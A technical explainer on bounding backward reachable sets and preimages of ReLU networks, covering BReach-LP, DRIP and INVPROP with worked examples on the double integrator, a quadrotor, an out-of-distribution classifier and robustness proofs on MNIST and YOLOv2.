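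Dividing the starting square into cells doesn't easily solve the problem. The cells would have to meet exactly at the boundary between the starting points from which the robot goes up and those from which it goes down. The network learned that boundary from data, so its location is hard to find. Any cell that crosses it has the same problem as the whole square.

Backward analysis starts from the obstacle, which is a single region. Since the controller steers away from it, few states lead there, and the boxes stay close to the obstacle for all nine steps. None of the boxes touches the starting square, which proves that no starting point in the square leads to a collision within that time. This took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the unsuccessful forward analysis.

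A ReLU network is continuous, so if some paths are above the centreline and others are below it, at least one must be exactly on it. In the formula that the network imitates, the robot's forward speed along the centreline falls to zero two units from the obstacle's centre, so a robot on that path stops before it reaches the obstacle. If a controller kept the robot moving forward there, the robot would hit the obstacle, and no analysis could certify that controller.

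Rober and colleagues also trained a deliberately faulty controller that drives the robot towards the obstacle from some positions. The fifth and sixth backward boxes overlapped the starting square, so the algorithm correctly did not certify the controller as safe. In simulation, the robot reached the obstacle in six seconds.

The certificates cover only the robot's positions at one-second intervals. The robot can move up to one unit in each direction per interval, so it could cross a corner of the obstacle between checks. An engineer would need to enlarge the target to rule this out.

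### The double integrator

The standard benchmark for comparing these methods is the double integrator, a vehicle on a line whose controller sets its acceleration u. The state consists of the position p and velocity v, and each step lasts one second:

p′ = p + v + 0.5u,  v′ = v + u.

The controller has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons. Everett and colleagues trained it on 2,420 examples from a model predictive controller, which chooses each action by solving an optimization problem over the next ten steps. Accelerations lie between −1 and 1. In the version that Kotha and colleagues describe, the obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, so a vehicle that passes those positions at a higher speed is not in the target set.

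The first linear program for this obstacle is

minimize p over p, v and u

subject to  4.5 ≤ p + v + 0.5u ≤ 5,
−0.25 ≤ v + u ≤ 0.25,
−1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

The minimum is 3.75, for a vehicle that moves at 1.25 and brakes as hard as it can. Three similar programs complete the box R = [3.75, 5.75] × [−1.25, 1.25]. Its area is 5, which is 20 times the area of the obstacle. The exact any-control set is a slanted hexagon with an area of 1.75, so about two thirds of the box is excess before the network is considered. BReach-LP then runs CROWN over this box and replaces the limits −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 with the resulting bounds.

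### How looseness compounds

The excess grows with each step back in time. If a box includes states that don't lead to the obstacle, the next box back also includes the states that lead to those. The larger target also has a larger any-control set, which makes the CROWN bounds looser.

ReBReach-LP reduces this error with a second pass. It first runs BReach-LP to obtain a box for every step, then recomputes the CROWN bounds over those boxes, which are smaller than the any-control sets. Its linear programs follow the whole path to the obstacle instead of a single step. Let xᵢ be the state i steps before the target, Pᵢ the BReach-LP box for that step, and Φᵢ, βᵢ, Ψᵢ and αᵢ the control bounds over that box. For a set t steps back, the program is

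minimize (then maximize) coordinate k of xₜ

subject to, for i = t, …, 1,
xᵢ₋₁ = Axᵢ + Buᵢ + c,
Φᵢxᵢ + βᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ Ψᵢxᵢ + αᵢ,
xᵢ ∈ Pᵢ,
and x₀ ∈ T.

A state stays in the new box only if some path takes it through all the later boxes and into the original obstacle. Applying both algorithms to the cart gives:

| Steps back | True set | BReach-LP | Ratio | ReBReach-LP | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
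| 1 | [−0.5, 0.33] | [−0.70, 0.33] | 1.24 | [−0.70, 0.33] | 1.24 |
| 2 | [−0.5, 0.22] | [−0.88, 0.22] | 1.53 | [−0.56, 0.22] | 1.08 |
| 3 | [−0.5, 0.15] | [−1.04, 0.15] | 1.84 | [−0.59, 0.15] | 1.14 |

The true set gets shorter at each step, but the BReach-LP interval gets longer. ReBReach-LP gives the same interval as BReach-LP at the first step and removes most of the excess length at the other two.

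The effect is larger on the double integrator. Rober and colleagues measured error as the excess area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around the true set. At the last step, BReach-LP had an error of 21.96, so its box had almost 23 times the area of the smallest box. ReBReach-LP reduced the error to 2.74 but increased the running time from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds. This measure leaves out the space between the true set and the smallest box around it, so the approximation ratios are higher than these errors suggest.

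In their longer paper, Rober and colleagues combined the two algorithms into HyBReach-LP, which applies the constraints on the whole path during the first pass. With a faster implementation, it took 0.84 seconds and had an error of 4.68. BReach-LP took about as long but had an error of 24.5, so there is little reason to use it on its own. ReBReach-LP was still the most accurate, with an error of 2.97, but took 1.43 seconds. The paper also covers nonlinear dynamics, using mixed-integer programs.

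### Splitting the backward set and the target

Input splitting also tightens the CROWN bounds. The algorithm divides the any-control set into cells and combines the boxes it computes for them. A uniform grid wastes computation on many cells that are far from any state that leads to the obstacle.

The longer paper therefore uses simulation to choose the splits. The algorithm samples random states from the any-control set, simulates them, and draws a box around those that reach the target. Any valid bounding box must contain this box, so splitting inside it would be pointless. The algorithm repeatedly splits the cell that extends furthest from the box, and stops splitting a cell when the linear constraints show that no state there can reach the target. The samples only guide the splits, so the guarantee doesn't depend on them.

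Guided splitting makes the most difference in higher dimensions. Rober and colleagues tested it on a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The coarsest uniform grid that could prove safety divided each variable into five, giving 15,625 cells, and took 3,796 seconds. Handling the linear programs more efficiently reduced this to 1,365 seconds, and guided splitting reduced it to 28. The proof needed only one backward step, because the first box was entirely inside the obstacle. This means that any state that leads to the obstacle in one step is already in it, so a quadrotor outside can never enter.

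On the double integrator, guided splitting took two seconds to match the error of a 100-by-100 grid, but that error was still above zero. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, explain why more splitting doesn't help. When the algorithm computes the set two steps back, it has tight control bounds for each cell of that set. For the next step forward in time, it uses a single pair of linear bounds that must hold over the whole box around the set one step back. Splitting the two-step set cannot tighten this pair. They found the same limit when they replaced the boxes with rotated rectangles that fitted the true sets better.

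Their solution is a hybrid method that splits the target as well as the any-control set. States that lead to one corner of the obstacle pass through smaller sets on the way, so a single pair of bounds is tighter at every later step. Splitting only the target works poorly because the size of the any-control set depends largely on the control limits. For the double integrator, shrinking the obstacle to a single point would only reduce the box around the any-control set from 2 by 2.5 to 1 by 2.

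Rober and colleagues compared the strategies over five steps and averaged the results over five randomly placed obstacles. With the target undivided and the backward set divided into 144 cells, the error had levelled off. Dividing the target into 16 cells and each cell's backward set into nine also gave 144 pieces, but brought the error close to zero. Overall, the hybrid method reduced the error by almost a factor of ten for the same computing time.

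### Shrinking the domain again and again

*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) reduces the need for splitting by using each over-approximation as the domain for the next. The box that BReach-LP computes for one step contains the whole backward reachable set and is usually smaller than R, so CROWN can run again over this box to give tighter bounds and a smaller set. This process can repeat, and it can stop at any time because every set in the sequence is a valid over-approximation.

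For the cart, the first round gives a left end of −0.7. Relaxing the ReLU over [−0.7, 0.33] moves it to −0.528, and a third round moves it to −0.505. The sequence converges to the true value, −0.5, here because the upper edge of the triangle meets the ReLU at both ends of the domain. In larger networks, the process can stall before reaching the exact answer. On the double integrator, Everett and colleagues found no further improvement after five rounds as long as they used boxes.

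They therefore replaced the boxes with polytopes whose sides come from the target. Suppose the target is {x : Gx ≤ g}, and let f(x) = Ax + Bπ(x) + c be the next state. CROWN can bound the combination of physics and controller directly, giving a matrix M and a vector m such that

Mx + m ≤ Gf(x)  for every x in the domain.

A state that leads to the target satisfies Gf(x) ≤ g, and therefore also Mx ≤ g − m. The inequalities Mx ≤ g − m become new sides of the over-approximation and replace many of the linear programs.

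DRIP also relaxes the network over the polytope itself instead of a box around it. It describes each point of the polytope as a weighted average of the corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A matrix of the corners converts these weights back into a state, and DRIP places this matrix in front of the network as an extra linear layer. CROWN can then compute bounds over the weights, where the minimum of a linear function is its smallest coefficient.

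Everett and colleagues tested these changes one at a time over five steps of the double integrator. With five rounds per step and sides taken from the target, the bounds were nearly perfect for the first three steps but somewhat loose for the last two. Relaxing over polytopes tightened the bounds for the last two steps. Without any splitting, the full method had 371 times less error than BReach-LP and took a similar time, about 0.3 seconds.

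DRIP also gives a stronger guarantee for the ground robot than the earlier proof, which covered one starting square and nine steps. Everett and colleagues divided the obstacle into four cells and ran 15 rounds for each. The resulting one-step over-approximation was entirely inside the obstacle, so a robot that starts outside the obstacle cannot be in it at any later step.

Each step adds the sides of the previous polytope to the next one. In the worst case, the number of sides grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of corners grows even faster in high dimensions. A variant of DRIP avoids listing the corners by relaxing over a box around each polytope, which gives looser bounds. Growth was not a problem in the published tests, but these have only two state coordinates and at most five steps. Kotha and colleagues found the DRIP implementation numerically unstable over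 ten steps, so they compared their own method, INVPROP, with ReBReach-LP instead. The approximation ratio was 1.46 for INVPROP and 4,021 for ReBReach-LP. DRIP uses the target only to shrink the set of inputs, whereas INVPROP uses it to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons directly.

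## INVPROP: bounding a preimage by propagating the output constraint

Shrinking the set of inputs tightens the bounds on hidden neurons only indirectly, and sometimes not at all. For example, the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals |x₁ − x₂|. If both inputs are between −1 and 1 and the target is all outputs of at most 0.1, the preimage is a narrow diagonal band between opposite corners of the domain. The smallest box around this band is the whole domain, so a method that refines a box never improves on the starting bounds of −2 and 2 for each pre-activation.

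The output constraint tightens the bounds on the neurons. ReLU(z) is never less than z, and neither term of the sum can be negative, so x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.1. By symmetry, it is at least −0.1. These bounds are 20 times narrower than the starting ones, and the triangles that relax the two neurons have 400 times less area.

INVPROP (inverse propagation), which Kotha and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, applies this kind of reasoning to every neuron in a network. It needs no linear programming solver and runs on GPUs, so tightening all the hidden bounds many times is practical.

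### One half-space for each direction

INVPROP encloses the preimage in half-spaces of the form c·x ≥ m. As in the first section, the best m for a direction c is the minimum of c·x over the preimage, and any lower number is also valid. The half-spaces for all directions intersect in the convex hull of the preimage, the smallest convex set that contains it. Finitely many directions give a somewhat larger polytope. For problems with two inputs, Kotha and colleagues use 40 directions, 9° apart.

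Finding the best m exactly requires solving a mixed-integer program, which Kotha and colleagues relax in two steps. They first replace each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation, as is standard, which gives a linear program.

Even the linear program is too slow for INVPROP. Solving one program per direction would be fast enough, but the triangles depend on the pre-activation bounds, and tightening those takes two more programs per neuron. The network for ten steps of the double integrator has 190 hidden neurons, so a single round of tightening would require 380 linear programs, and one round is not enough. The second step therefore replaces each linear program with its Lagrangian dual, a related maximization problem in which any trial solution gives a valid bound.

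### Turning the output constraint into a penalty

Write the output constraint as Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, with one row for each inequality. Now give each row a multiplier γ ≥ 0, drop the constraint, and minimize this expression over the whole domain X:

c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d).

For any x in the preimage, the added term is zero or negative. The minimum over X therefore cannot exceed the minimum of c·x over the preimage, so it is a valid m. This holds for every γ ≥ 0, so the half-space always contains the whole preimage, though a badly chosen γ makes it loose.

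The expression also restricts x only by the domain, as in forward verification. Kotha and colleagues point out that it is a forward problem for the same network with an added connection that carries the input directly to the output. A forward verifier can bound it without new theory.

Their Theorem 1 gives the resulting bound as a formula. Let the network have L linear layers with weights W₁, …, W_L and biases b₁, …, b_L, and merge H and d into the last layer, so that the constraint only requires every output to be at most 0. The calculation carries a vector of coefficients from the output back to the input:

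1. At the output, set ν_L = −γ.
2. To cross a linear layer, compute ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀνᵢ₊₁.
3. To cross a ReLU layer, multiply each entry of ν̂ᵢ by the factor below, which gives νᵢ.

| Neuron | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Always on (l ≥ 0) | 1 |
| Always off (u ≤ 0) | 0 |
| Unstable, with a positive entry in ν̂ᵢ | u/(u − l) |
| Unstable, with a negative entry in ν̂ᵢ | α, any number from 0 to 1 |

The lower bound on c·x is then

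g(α, γ) = min over x in the input box of (c − W₁ᵀν₁)·x − Σ νᵢ·bᵢ + Σ ν̂ · ul/(u − l),

where the first sum covers all the layers and the last covers the unstable neurons with positive entries. The minimum over the box needs no solver. Each input takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative.

The factors for unstable neurons come from the triangle. In the dual, each of the triangle's three edges has its own multiplier: λ for the upper edge (u − l)a ≤ u(z − l), τ for a ≥ z, and μ for a ≥ 0. The linear program lets a and z take any value, so the minimum would be minus infinity unless their total coefficients are zero. That requirement gives two equations:

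ν̂ = (u − l)λ − μ − τ  and  ν = uλ − τ.

Using the upper edge and a lower edge together never improves the bound. If ν̂ is positive, only λ is nonzero. It equals ν̂/(u − l), so ν is ν̂ times u/(u − l), the slope of the upper edge. If ν̂ is negative, μ and τ sum to its magnitude, and α is the fraction assigned to τ. This α is also the slope of a line through the origin that stays below the ReLU. Setting α = 0 uses the edge a ≥ 0, setting α = 1 uses a ≥ z, and values in between combine the two.

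The same recursion bounds hidden neurons. To bound a pre-activation from below, INVPROP sets c to zero and subtracts 1 from that neuron's entry when the calculation reaches its layer. For an upper bound, it adds 1 instead and reverses the sign of the result. The multipliers γ make these bounds depend on the layers above, which ordinary bound propagation ignores. With γ = 0, the calculation for a hidden neuron reduces to the ordinary method, CROWN with adjustable slopes. For an input, γ = 0 gives only the edge of the domain.

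By linear programming duality, the best α and γ give exactly the minimum of the linear program, so the second step doesn't loosen the bound if the search finds them. INVPROP searches by gradient ascent, using standard software for training neural networks. It can stop early, but the bound will be looser.

### A network with two neurons

Kotha and colleagues illustrate the problem using the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) on the domain [−2, 2], with target outputs between 1 and 1.02. The output is below 1 when x is negative and equals 2x + 1 otherwise, so the preimage is [0, 0.01].

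The pre-activation of the first neuron is x, which forward propagation bounds to [−2, 2]. Working back from the output alone gives an upper bound of 1.02, because the two terms are never negative, but no lower bound. Intersecting the two ranges leaves [−2, 1.02], about 300 times as long as the true range. A tight bound has to use the constraints on both sides of the neuron together.

The theorem does this. On the starting domain, the pre-activations lie in [−2, 2] and [−1, 3], so the upper edges have slopes 2/4 and 3/4. To find a lower limit for x, set c = 1 and put the multiplier γ on the constraint f(x) ≥ 1, which becomes 1 − f(x) ≤ 0. Both entries of ν̂ equal γ. Crossing the ReLUs turns them into 0.5γ and 0.75γ, and the formula becomes

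g(γ) = min over x in [−2, 2] of (1 − 1.25γ)x − 1.5γ.

This equals −2 + γ up to γ = 0.8 and 2 − 4γ beyond it. At γ = 0, the bound is −2, the edge of the domain. It rises to −1.2 at γ = 0.8 and then falls. At γ = 2 it is −6, which is still valid but looser than the −2 obtained without the output constraint.

The upper limit for x depends on α instead, because it uses the lower edges of the triangles. The implementation starts every α at 0.5. With both slopes at that value, the best γ gives only x ≤ 0.52. Gradient ascent can raise both slopes to 1, which gives x ≤ 0.01, the exact answer.

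One round thus leaves [−1.2, 0.01]. The lower bound is loose partly because replacing a constraint with a penalty loses precision when the network is not linear. Even with the true network in place of the triangles, minimizing x + γ(1 − f(x)) gives −1.2 at best. A more exact forward verifier would therefore not improve the lower bound unless the domain shrinks.

The new interval does shrink it. Both pre-activations now have narrower ranges, [−1.2, 0.01] and [−0.2, 1.01], and the upper edges of their triangles add up to 1.02(x + 1.2)/1.21. For this to reach 1, x must be at least −0.0137. In the third round, x + 1 is positive throughout, so the second neuron is no longer unstable and needs no triangle. Repeating the calculation gives:

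| Round | Interval before | Interval after | Approximation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [−2, 2] | [−1.2, 0.01] | 121 |
| 2 | [−1.2, 0.01] | [−0.0137, 0.01] | 2.4 |
| 3 | [−0.0137, 0.01] | [−0.0041, 0.01] | 1.4 |
| 4 | [−0.0041, 0.01] | [−0.0017, 0.01] | 1.2 |

After that, the error at the lower end roughly halves in each round and tends to zero.

Forward propagation can bound every layer in a single pass from input to output, because each layer's bounds depend only on the layers before it. With the output constraint included, a layer's bounds also depend on the triangles in later layers, and those triangles depend on the layer's own bounds. In the toy network, the lower limit on the first neuron depends on how loose the second neuron's triangle is, which depends on the range of x. The computation needs repeating because tightening one bound can make it possible to tighten others.

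Most forward verifiers compute their hidden bounds once and keep them. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that hidden neurons typically outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating their bounds takes more computation than the tighter relaxation saves. But keeping them fixed loosens the preimage bound, which in the toy calculation would never improve past −1.2.

The tent function from the first section benefits in the same way. If each round uses the interval left by the triangles in the previous round as its domain, the calculation reaches the exact preimage after six rounds starting from [−3, 3] and after 19 starting from [−10, 10]. Here the wider domain requires more rounds but gives the same precision. This is not true in general, and in one of the experiments below INVPROP stopped well short of the best convex set.

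### The full algorithm

INVPROP begins with hidden bounds from ordinary forward methods. Kotha and colleagues use interval arithmetic and then a tighter symbolic method, which reduces the total running time considerably. The main loop then has three steps:

1. Go through the layers from the last hidden layer back to the input. For each neuron, improve the lower and the upper bound by gradient ascent on g, using the current bounds on all the other neurons.
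2. Improve the position m of each half-space in the same way.
3. Return to the first step, unless the half-spaces have stopped moving.

Each bound has its own α and γ, and the algorithm handles all the neurons in a layer in parallel. The hidden bounds depend on the domain and the output constraint but not on the directions c, so the algorithm can compute them once and reuse them for every half-space. Adding more directions therefore takes little extra work.

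When tightening stalls, INVPROP can split the input box along one coordinate, run the algorithm on each part, and take the union of the results. Splitting tightens the triangles and allows the union to be non-convex. In the toy network, one cut at 0 gives the exact preimage in one round. On the left of the cut, the first neuron is off and the relaxation leaves only the point x = 0. On the right, both neurons are on and the network is linear.

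The developers of auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for bound propagation, have since included INVPROP among its algorithms.

### Ten steps back on the double integrator

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on the double integrator, the vehicle on a line from the previous section. To apply it to a controlled system, they wrote the physics and the controller as a single ReLU network. The next state depends directly on the current state as well as on the controller's output, so they carried each state variable y through the ReLU layers as ReLU(y − M) + M, where M is a lower bound on y. Since y − M is never negative, the extra neurons are always active and don't loosen the bounds.

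One time step becomes a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons. Joining ten copies in sequence and merging the linear layers where they meet gives a network of 21 layers. The preimage of the obstacle under this network is the backward reachable set ten steps back.

The algorithm works up to ten steps one at a time. To go from nine to ten, it adds a new copy at the input end and reuses the hidden bounds already computed for the other copies. It tightens the new layers against the original obstacle, so the excess in the nine-step polytope doesn't pass into the ten-step one. BReach-LP instead uses the box from one step as the target for the next.

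The comparison was with ReBReach-LP, the two-pass linear programming method of Rober and colleagues:

| Method | Input splitting | Approximation ratio | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReBReach-LP | Yes | 4,021 | 42.9 s |
| INVPROP | No | 1.46 | 17.9 s |

INVPROP's set is about 2,750 times smaller and took less than half the time, although the algorithm optimizes many more quantities.

The shapes of the sets could explain part of this gap, but not most of it. ReBReach-LP returns boxes, which fit long, slanted sets loosely, while INVPROP returned polytopes with up to 40 sides. Kotha and colleagues recorded how INVPROP's polytope improved during the ten-step calculation. Over about 60 passes, the bounds on the second hidden layer became roughly 100 times narrower, and the approximation ratio fell by four orders of magnitude. The polytope had the same 40 directions throughout, yet before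 the tightening it was about as loose as the ReBReach-LP result.

The test is small, with two state variables and a controller of ten neurons, but it is demanding because relaxation errors can build up across 20 hidden layers.

### A quadrotor with six state variables

The second control test is the simplified quadrotor of Rober and colleagues. The quadrotor starts about five units from the centre of an obstacle and moves towards it at about one unit per step. The controller steers the quadrotor around the obstacle and pushes it away at close range, so few states lead to a collision. One step, written as a ReLU network, has layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 neurons.

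Kotha and colleagues used six directions, two for each position coordinate, instead of 40. These directions give a box in the three position dimensions, and the volumes below are for that box only.

| Method | Regions | Volume of the box | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReBReach-LP | 1 | 64 | 11.8 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 15,625 | 0.064 | 662.2 s |
| INVPROP | 1 | 0.0000249 | 213.8 s |

Cubes with these volumes would have sides of 4, 0.4 and about 0.03. For comparison, the obstacle is a cube with sides of 2.

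The published paper gives inconsistent figures for the improvement. Kotha and colleagues write that INVPROP's box is 257 times smaller than the best ReBReach-LP result, but the volumes in their table give a factor of about 2,570. Either the text or the smallest volume in the table must be wrong by a factor of ten. INVPROP's box is by far the smallest with either figure. The text also gives a speed-up of 3.29, while the times in the table give 3.1.

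Rober and colleagues had already proved the system safe with 15,625 regions, so INVPROP's smaller box does not necessarily prove more. But INVPROP computes it without splitting the input, which matters for larger systems because an equally fine grid for 12 variables would have 244 million regions.

The speed advantage is less certain. Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with a uniform grid, but not with the guided splitting that Rober and colleagues had used to cut the time for their safety proof to 28 seconds. The two times are not directly comparable, because the computers were different and guided splitting was used to prove safety rather than to find the smallest possible box. Still, guided splitting may be faster for someone who only needs to know whether this quadrotor is safe.

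### Which inputs a classifier accepts as familiar

The third test uses a classifier instead of a physical system. A classifier has to choose one of its classes even for an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in its training data. One remedy is to add an output that scores how unfamiliar the input is, and to train it on examples far from the real data. The classifier then accepts an input as familiar when at least one ordinary class scores at least as high as the unfamiliarity output.

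Testing the classifier on samples can reveal mistakes but cannot rule out others. The preimage of "familiar" contains every input in the domain that the classifier labels familiar, so if an over-approximation of this set stays close to the training data, the classifier provably rejects everything further away.

Kotha and colleagues trained a two-input classifier on two clusters of points, with randomly chosen points away from both clusters as the unfamiliar examples. The network has layers of 200, 200, 3 and 2 neurons. Its output set is max(y₀, y₁) ≥ y₂, where y₂ is the unfamiliarity score. This set is not convex, so linear inequalities on the three scores cannot describe it. They therefore compute the maximum inside the network as ReLU(y₀ − y₁) + y₁, which adds one ReLU layer and turns the condition into a single linear inequality on the new outputs.

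| Method | Input regions | Approximation ratio | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP | 1 | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP | 4 | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

All three rows use 40 directions. The mixed-integer program places every half-space exactly, so 1.47 is the best possible ratio for one polytope with those directions. The excess comes mainly from the dents in the preimage. Without splitting, INVPROP's polytope has about three times the area of the exact polytope. Repeated tightening removed all the looseness of the triangles in the toy network, but it did not do so here.

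Cutting the domain into four quadrants reduced the ratio to 1.14. This is lower than the mixed-integer program's ratio because the union of four polytopes can follow some of the dents, and it took 130 times less computing time. Some of the speed probably comes from the hardware, since INVPROP can use a graphics processor. The test shows that, at least with two inputs, a few cuts can reduce the ratio more than computing the half-spaces exactly. It doesn't show that INVPROP is more accurate than exact optimization, because an exact solver could also use the four quadrants and would then give a ratio at least as good.

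### Depth and dimension

Kotha and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to refine all the hidden bounds grows with the square of the network's depth, compared with linear growth for traditional forward verification. A deeper network has more layers whose bounds need tightening, and tightening the bounds of any one layer means propagating the output constraint back through the layers after it and then on to the input. Reusing bounds from earlier time steps helps with control problems, but an ordinary classifier has no such bounds to reuse.

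The number of inputs causes more trouble, because the half-spaces have to cover every direction. A spacing of 9° would take 40 directions in the plane, roughly 500 in three dimensions and more than 300,000 in six. For high-dimensional inputs, Kotha and colleagues therefore recommend boxes, which need only two half-spaces per dimension, though they expect poor results for rounder shapes such as spheres. The smallest box around a ball has 1.27 times the ball's volume in two dimensions, 12 times in six and 400 times in ten, and even perfect bounds on every neuron would not reduce that excess.

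Splitting could reduce it, but INVPROP splits only the input domain, and Kotha and colleagues warn that their strategy might not scale to higher dimensions. Cutting every input range in two, as in the classifier test, would give more than a million regions for 20 inputs. Neuron splitting does not multiply regions with the number of inputs in this way, but an earlier version of the paper lists it among the features the implementation lacks.

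Some methods use the output constraint with less computation. Slides for the α,β-CROWN Team's *Clip and Verify* describe a method that treats the linear bound a verifier has already computed for the output as a constraint on the input, then shrinks the input box with a direct formula. In the toy network, this gives x ≥ −1.2 without gradient ascent. Kotha and colleagues suggest reducing INVPROP's computation by tightening only the layers closest to the output. They did this in robustness proofs for an object detector with 167,000 neurons, where the input region was already small and the result did not need to describe the preimage.

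## Using the unsafe output set to speed up robustness proofs

Proving robustness is a forward problem in which the verifier has to show that a classifier gives the same answer for every image close to a given one. Let X be the set of those images, and let f(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The verifier has to prove that f(x) > 0 for every x in X. Methods for bounding preimages can make this proof faster, even though it doesn't require describing any preimage.

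### Assuming that a counterexample exists

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose some x in X has f(x) ≤ 0. The verifier adds this inequality as an output constraint and tightens the bounds on the inputs and hidden neurons, as it would when over-approximating a preimage. If the constraints then contradict each other, no such x exists and the property holds.

The tightened bounds are guaranteed only for inputs with f(x) ≤ 0, so they may be false for most of X. The proof is still sound, since those are the only inputs that could violate the property. If the property is false, the tightened bounds still include every counterexample, so the verifier cannot reach a contradiction.

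Kotha and colleagues use this argument in INVPROP, but their paper once misprints the added constraint as f(x) ≥ 0, which would keep the correctly classified inputs and remove the counterexamples. Their formula a few lines earlier correctly has f(x) ≤ 0.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. Two inputs between −1 and 1 produce the outputs y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5), and the property is y₂ − y₁ > 0. The neuron for y₂ is always on. The neuron for y₁ has a pre-activation between −2 and 2, so the upper edge of its triangle is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Substituting this edge for y₁ gives

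y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

The right-hand side falls to −0.5 at the corner (−1, −1), so ordinary bound propagation fails to prove the property.

Assume that y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. The right-hand side must also be at most 0, so x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. Only a small corner of the square satisfies this, with x₁ between −1 and 0 and x₂ between −1 and −2/3. In that corner, the pre-activation of the unstable neuron lies between −1/3 and 1, and its triangle relaxation has a twelfth of the original area. Running bound propagation again with these ranges gives y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25, which contradicts the assumption and proves the property.

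The value 0.25 is useful only for deriving the contradiction. It is below the true minimum of y₂ − y₁ on the square, which is 0.5, but because the calculation starts from a false assumption, it could also have produced a number above that minimum.

### DeepSRGR: one linear program per bound

Yang and colleagues built this argument into a tool called DeepSRGR, which works as follows:

1. Run DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method similar to CROWN, and stop if it proves the property.
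2. Otherwise, pick a rival class that DeepPoly could not exclude, and assume that it scores at least as high as the correct class.
3. Solve linear programs for the smallest and largest value of every input and every unstable neuron under this assumption.
4. Run DeepPoly again with the new bounds. If there is still no contradiction, return to step 3, and give up after five rounds.

A network misclassifies an image if any rival class scores higher than the correct one, so the unsafe set is a union of half-spaces. A single system of linear inequalities cannot describe this union, so each rival needs its own proof. After excluding one rival, DeepSRGR adds the constraint that the correct class scores at least as high as that rival to the next proof. It therefore starts with the rivals that seem easiest to exclude.

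Yang and colleagues also found they could replace the inequality with an equation. The network is continuous and X is connected, so if the correct class has the highest score at the original image but not everywhere in X, it must tie for the highest score at some point in X. Ruling out ties is therefore enough to prove robustness, and the set of ties is smaller than the set defined by the inequality.

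They tested DeepSRGR on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, using four networks and 50 images for each. DeepPoly alone verified 72 of the 200 cases, and DeepSRGR verified 127. But the linear programs were slow, and the average time per image ranged from 13 minutes on the smallest network to two and a half hours on the largest, on a server running up to 96 processes at once. On the smallest network, raising the limit from five rounds to 20 settled two of the 15 remaining images, and raising it to 50 settled no more. The tool also ignores floating-point rounding errors, so its proofs strictly apply only to exact arithmetic.

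### Adding INVPROP to a forward verifier

INVPROP can tighten the same bounds without a linear programming solver. In 2023, Kotha and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. They repeated the MNIST test with a five-minute limit per image. The table gives the number of images verified out of 50, with the average time in brackets.

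| Hidden layers × neurons | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 100 | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
| 6 × 100 | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 × 200 | 25 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

Kotha and colleagues list 31 verified images for DeepSRGR on the 6 × 200 network, which would put it ahead of INVPROP. The table instead uses 25, from Yang and colleagues' own results.

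Most of the improvement over DeepSRGR comes from α,β-CROWN itself, which was already faster and verified more images on every network. Adding the output constraint raised the total number of verified images from 149 to 154 and reduced the average time on three of the four networks.

The larger test used a modified version of YOLOv2, an object detector, with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. It was an unscored benchmark at the 2023 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. A counterexample in this benchmark has to meet several output conditions at once, so assuming that one exists gives a strong constraint. Kotha and colleagues set aside 348 of the 464 cases because α,β-CROWN could prove them within four seconds without tightening any hidden bounds. Of the 116 harder cases, α,β-CROWN verified 48 within five minutes each. With INVPROP, it verified 54 and was faster on almost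 all the cases that either version solved.

Kotha and colleagues tightened the bounds on only the last two hidden layers of the detector, so the running time grows linearly with the network's depth instead of quadratically.

### Clipping the input box

Even this reduced version is too slow to repeat for every subproblem in branch and bound, which can create millions of them. *Clip-and-Verify*, which became part of α,β-CROWN in 2025, uses an output constraint that the verifier has already computed. To bound f on a subregion, the verifier finds a linear function with a·x + c ≤ f(x). If its minimum over the subregion is positive, the subregion is safe. Otherwise, verifiers used to discard the function and split the subregion. But every input with a·x + c > 0 is safe, so a counterexample can exist only where a·x + c ≤ 0.

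**Relaxed clipping** shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains this remaining part. If the minimum of a·x + c over the box is −s, each input xᵢ can move at most s/|aᵢ| from its value at that minimum. In the two-neuron example, s is 0.5 and the coefficients are 0.5 and 1.5, so x₁ can move by at most 1 and x₂ by at most 1/3. DeepSRGR finds the same ranges with linear programs.

The verifier also stores linear bounds on the hidden neurons. These remain valid on the smaller box, so the verifier only has to recalculate their minimum and maximum there. For one network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full round of bound propagation.

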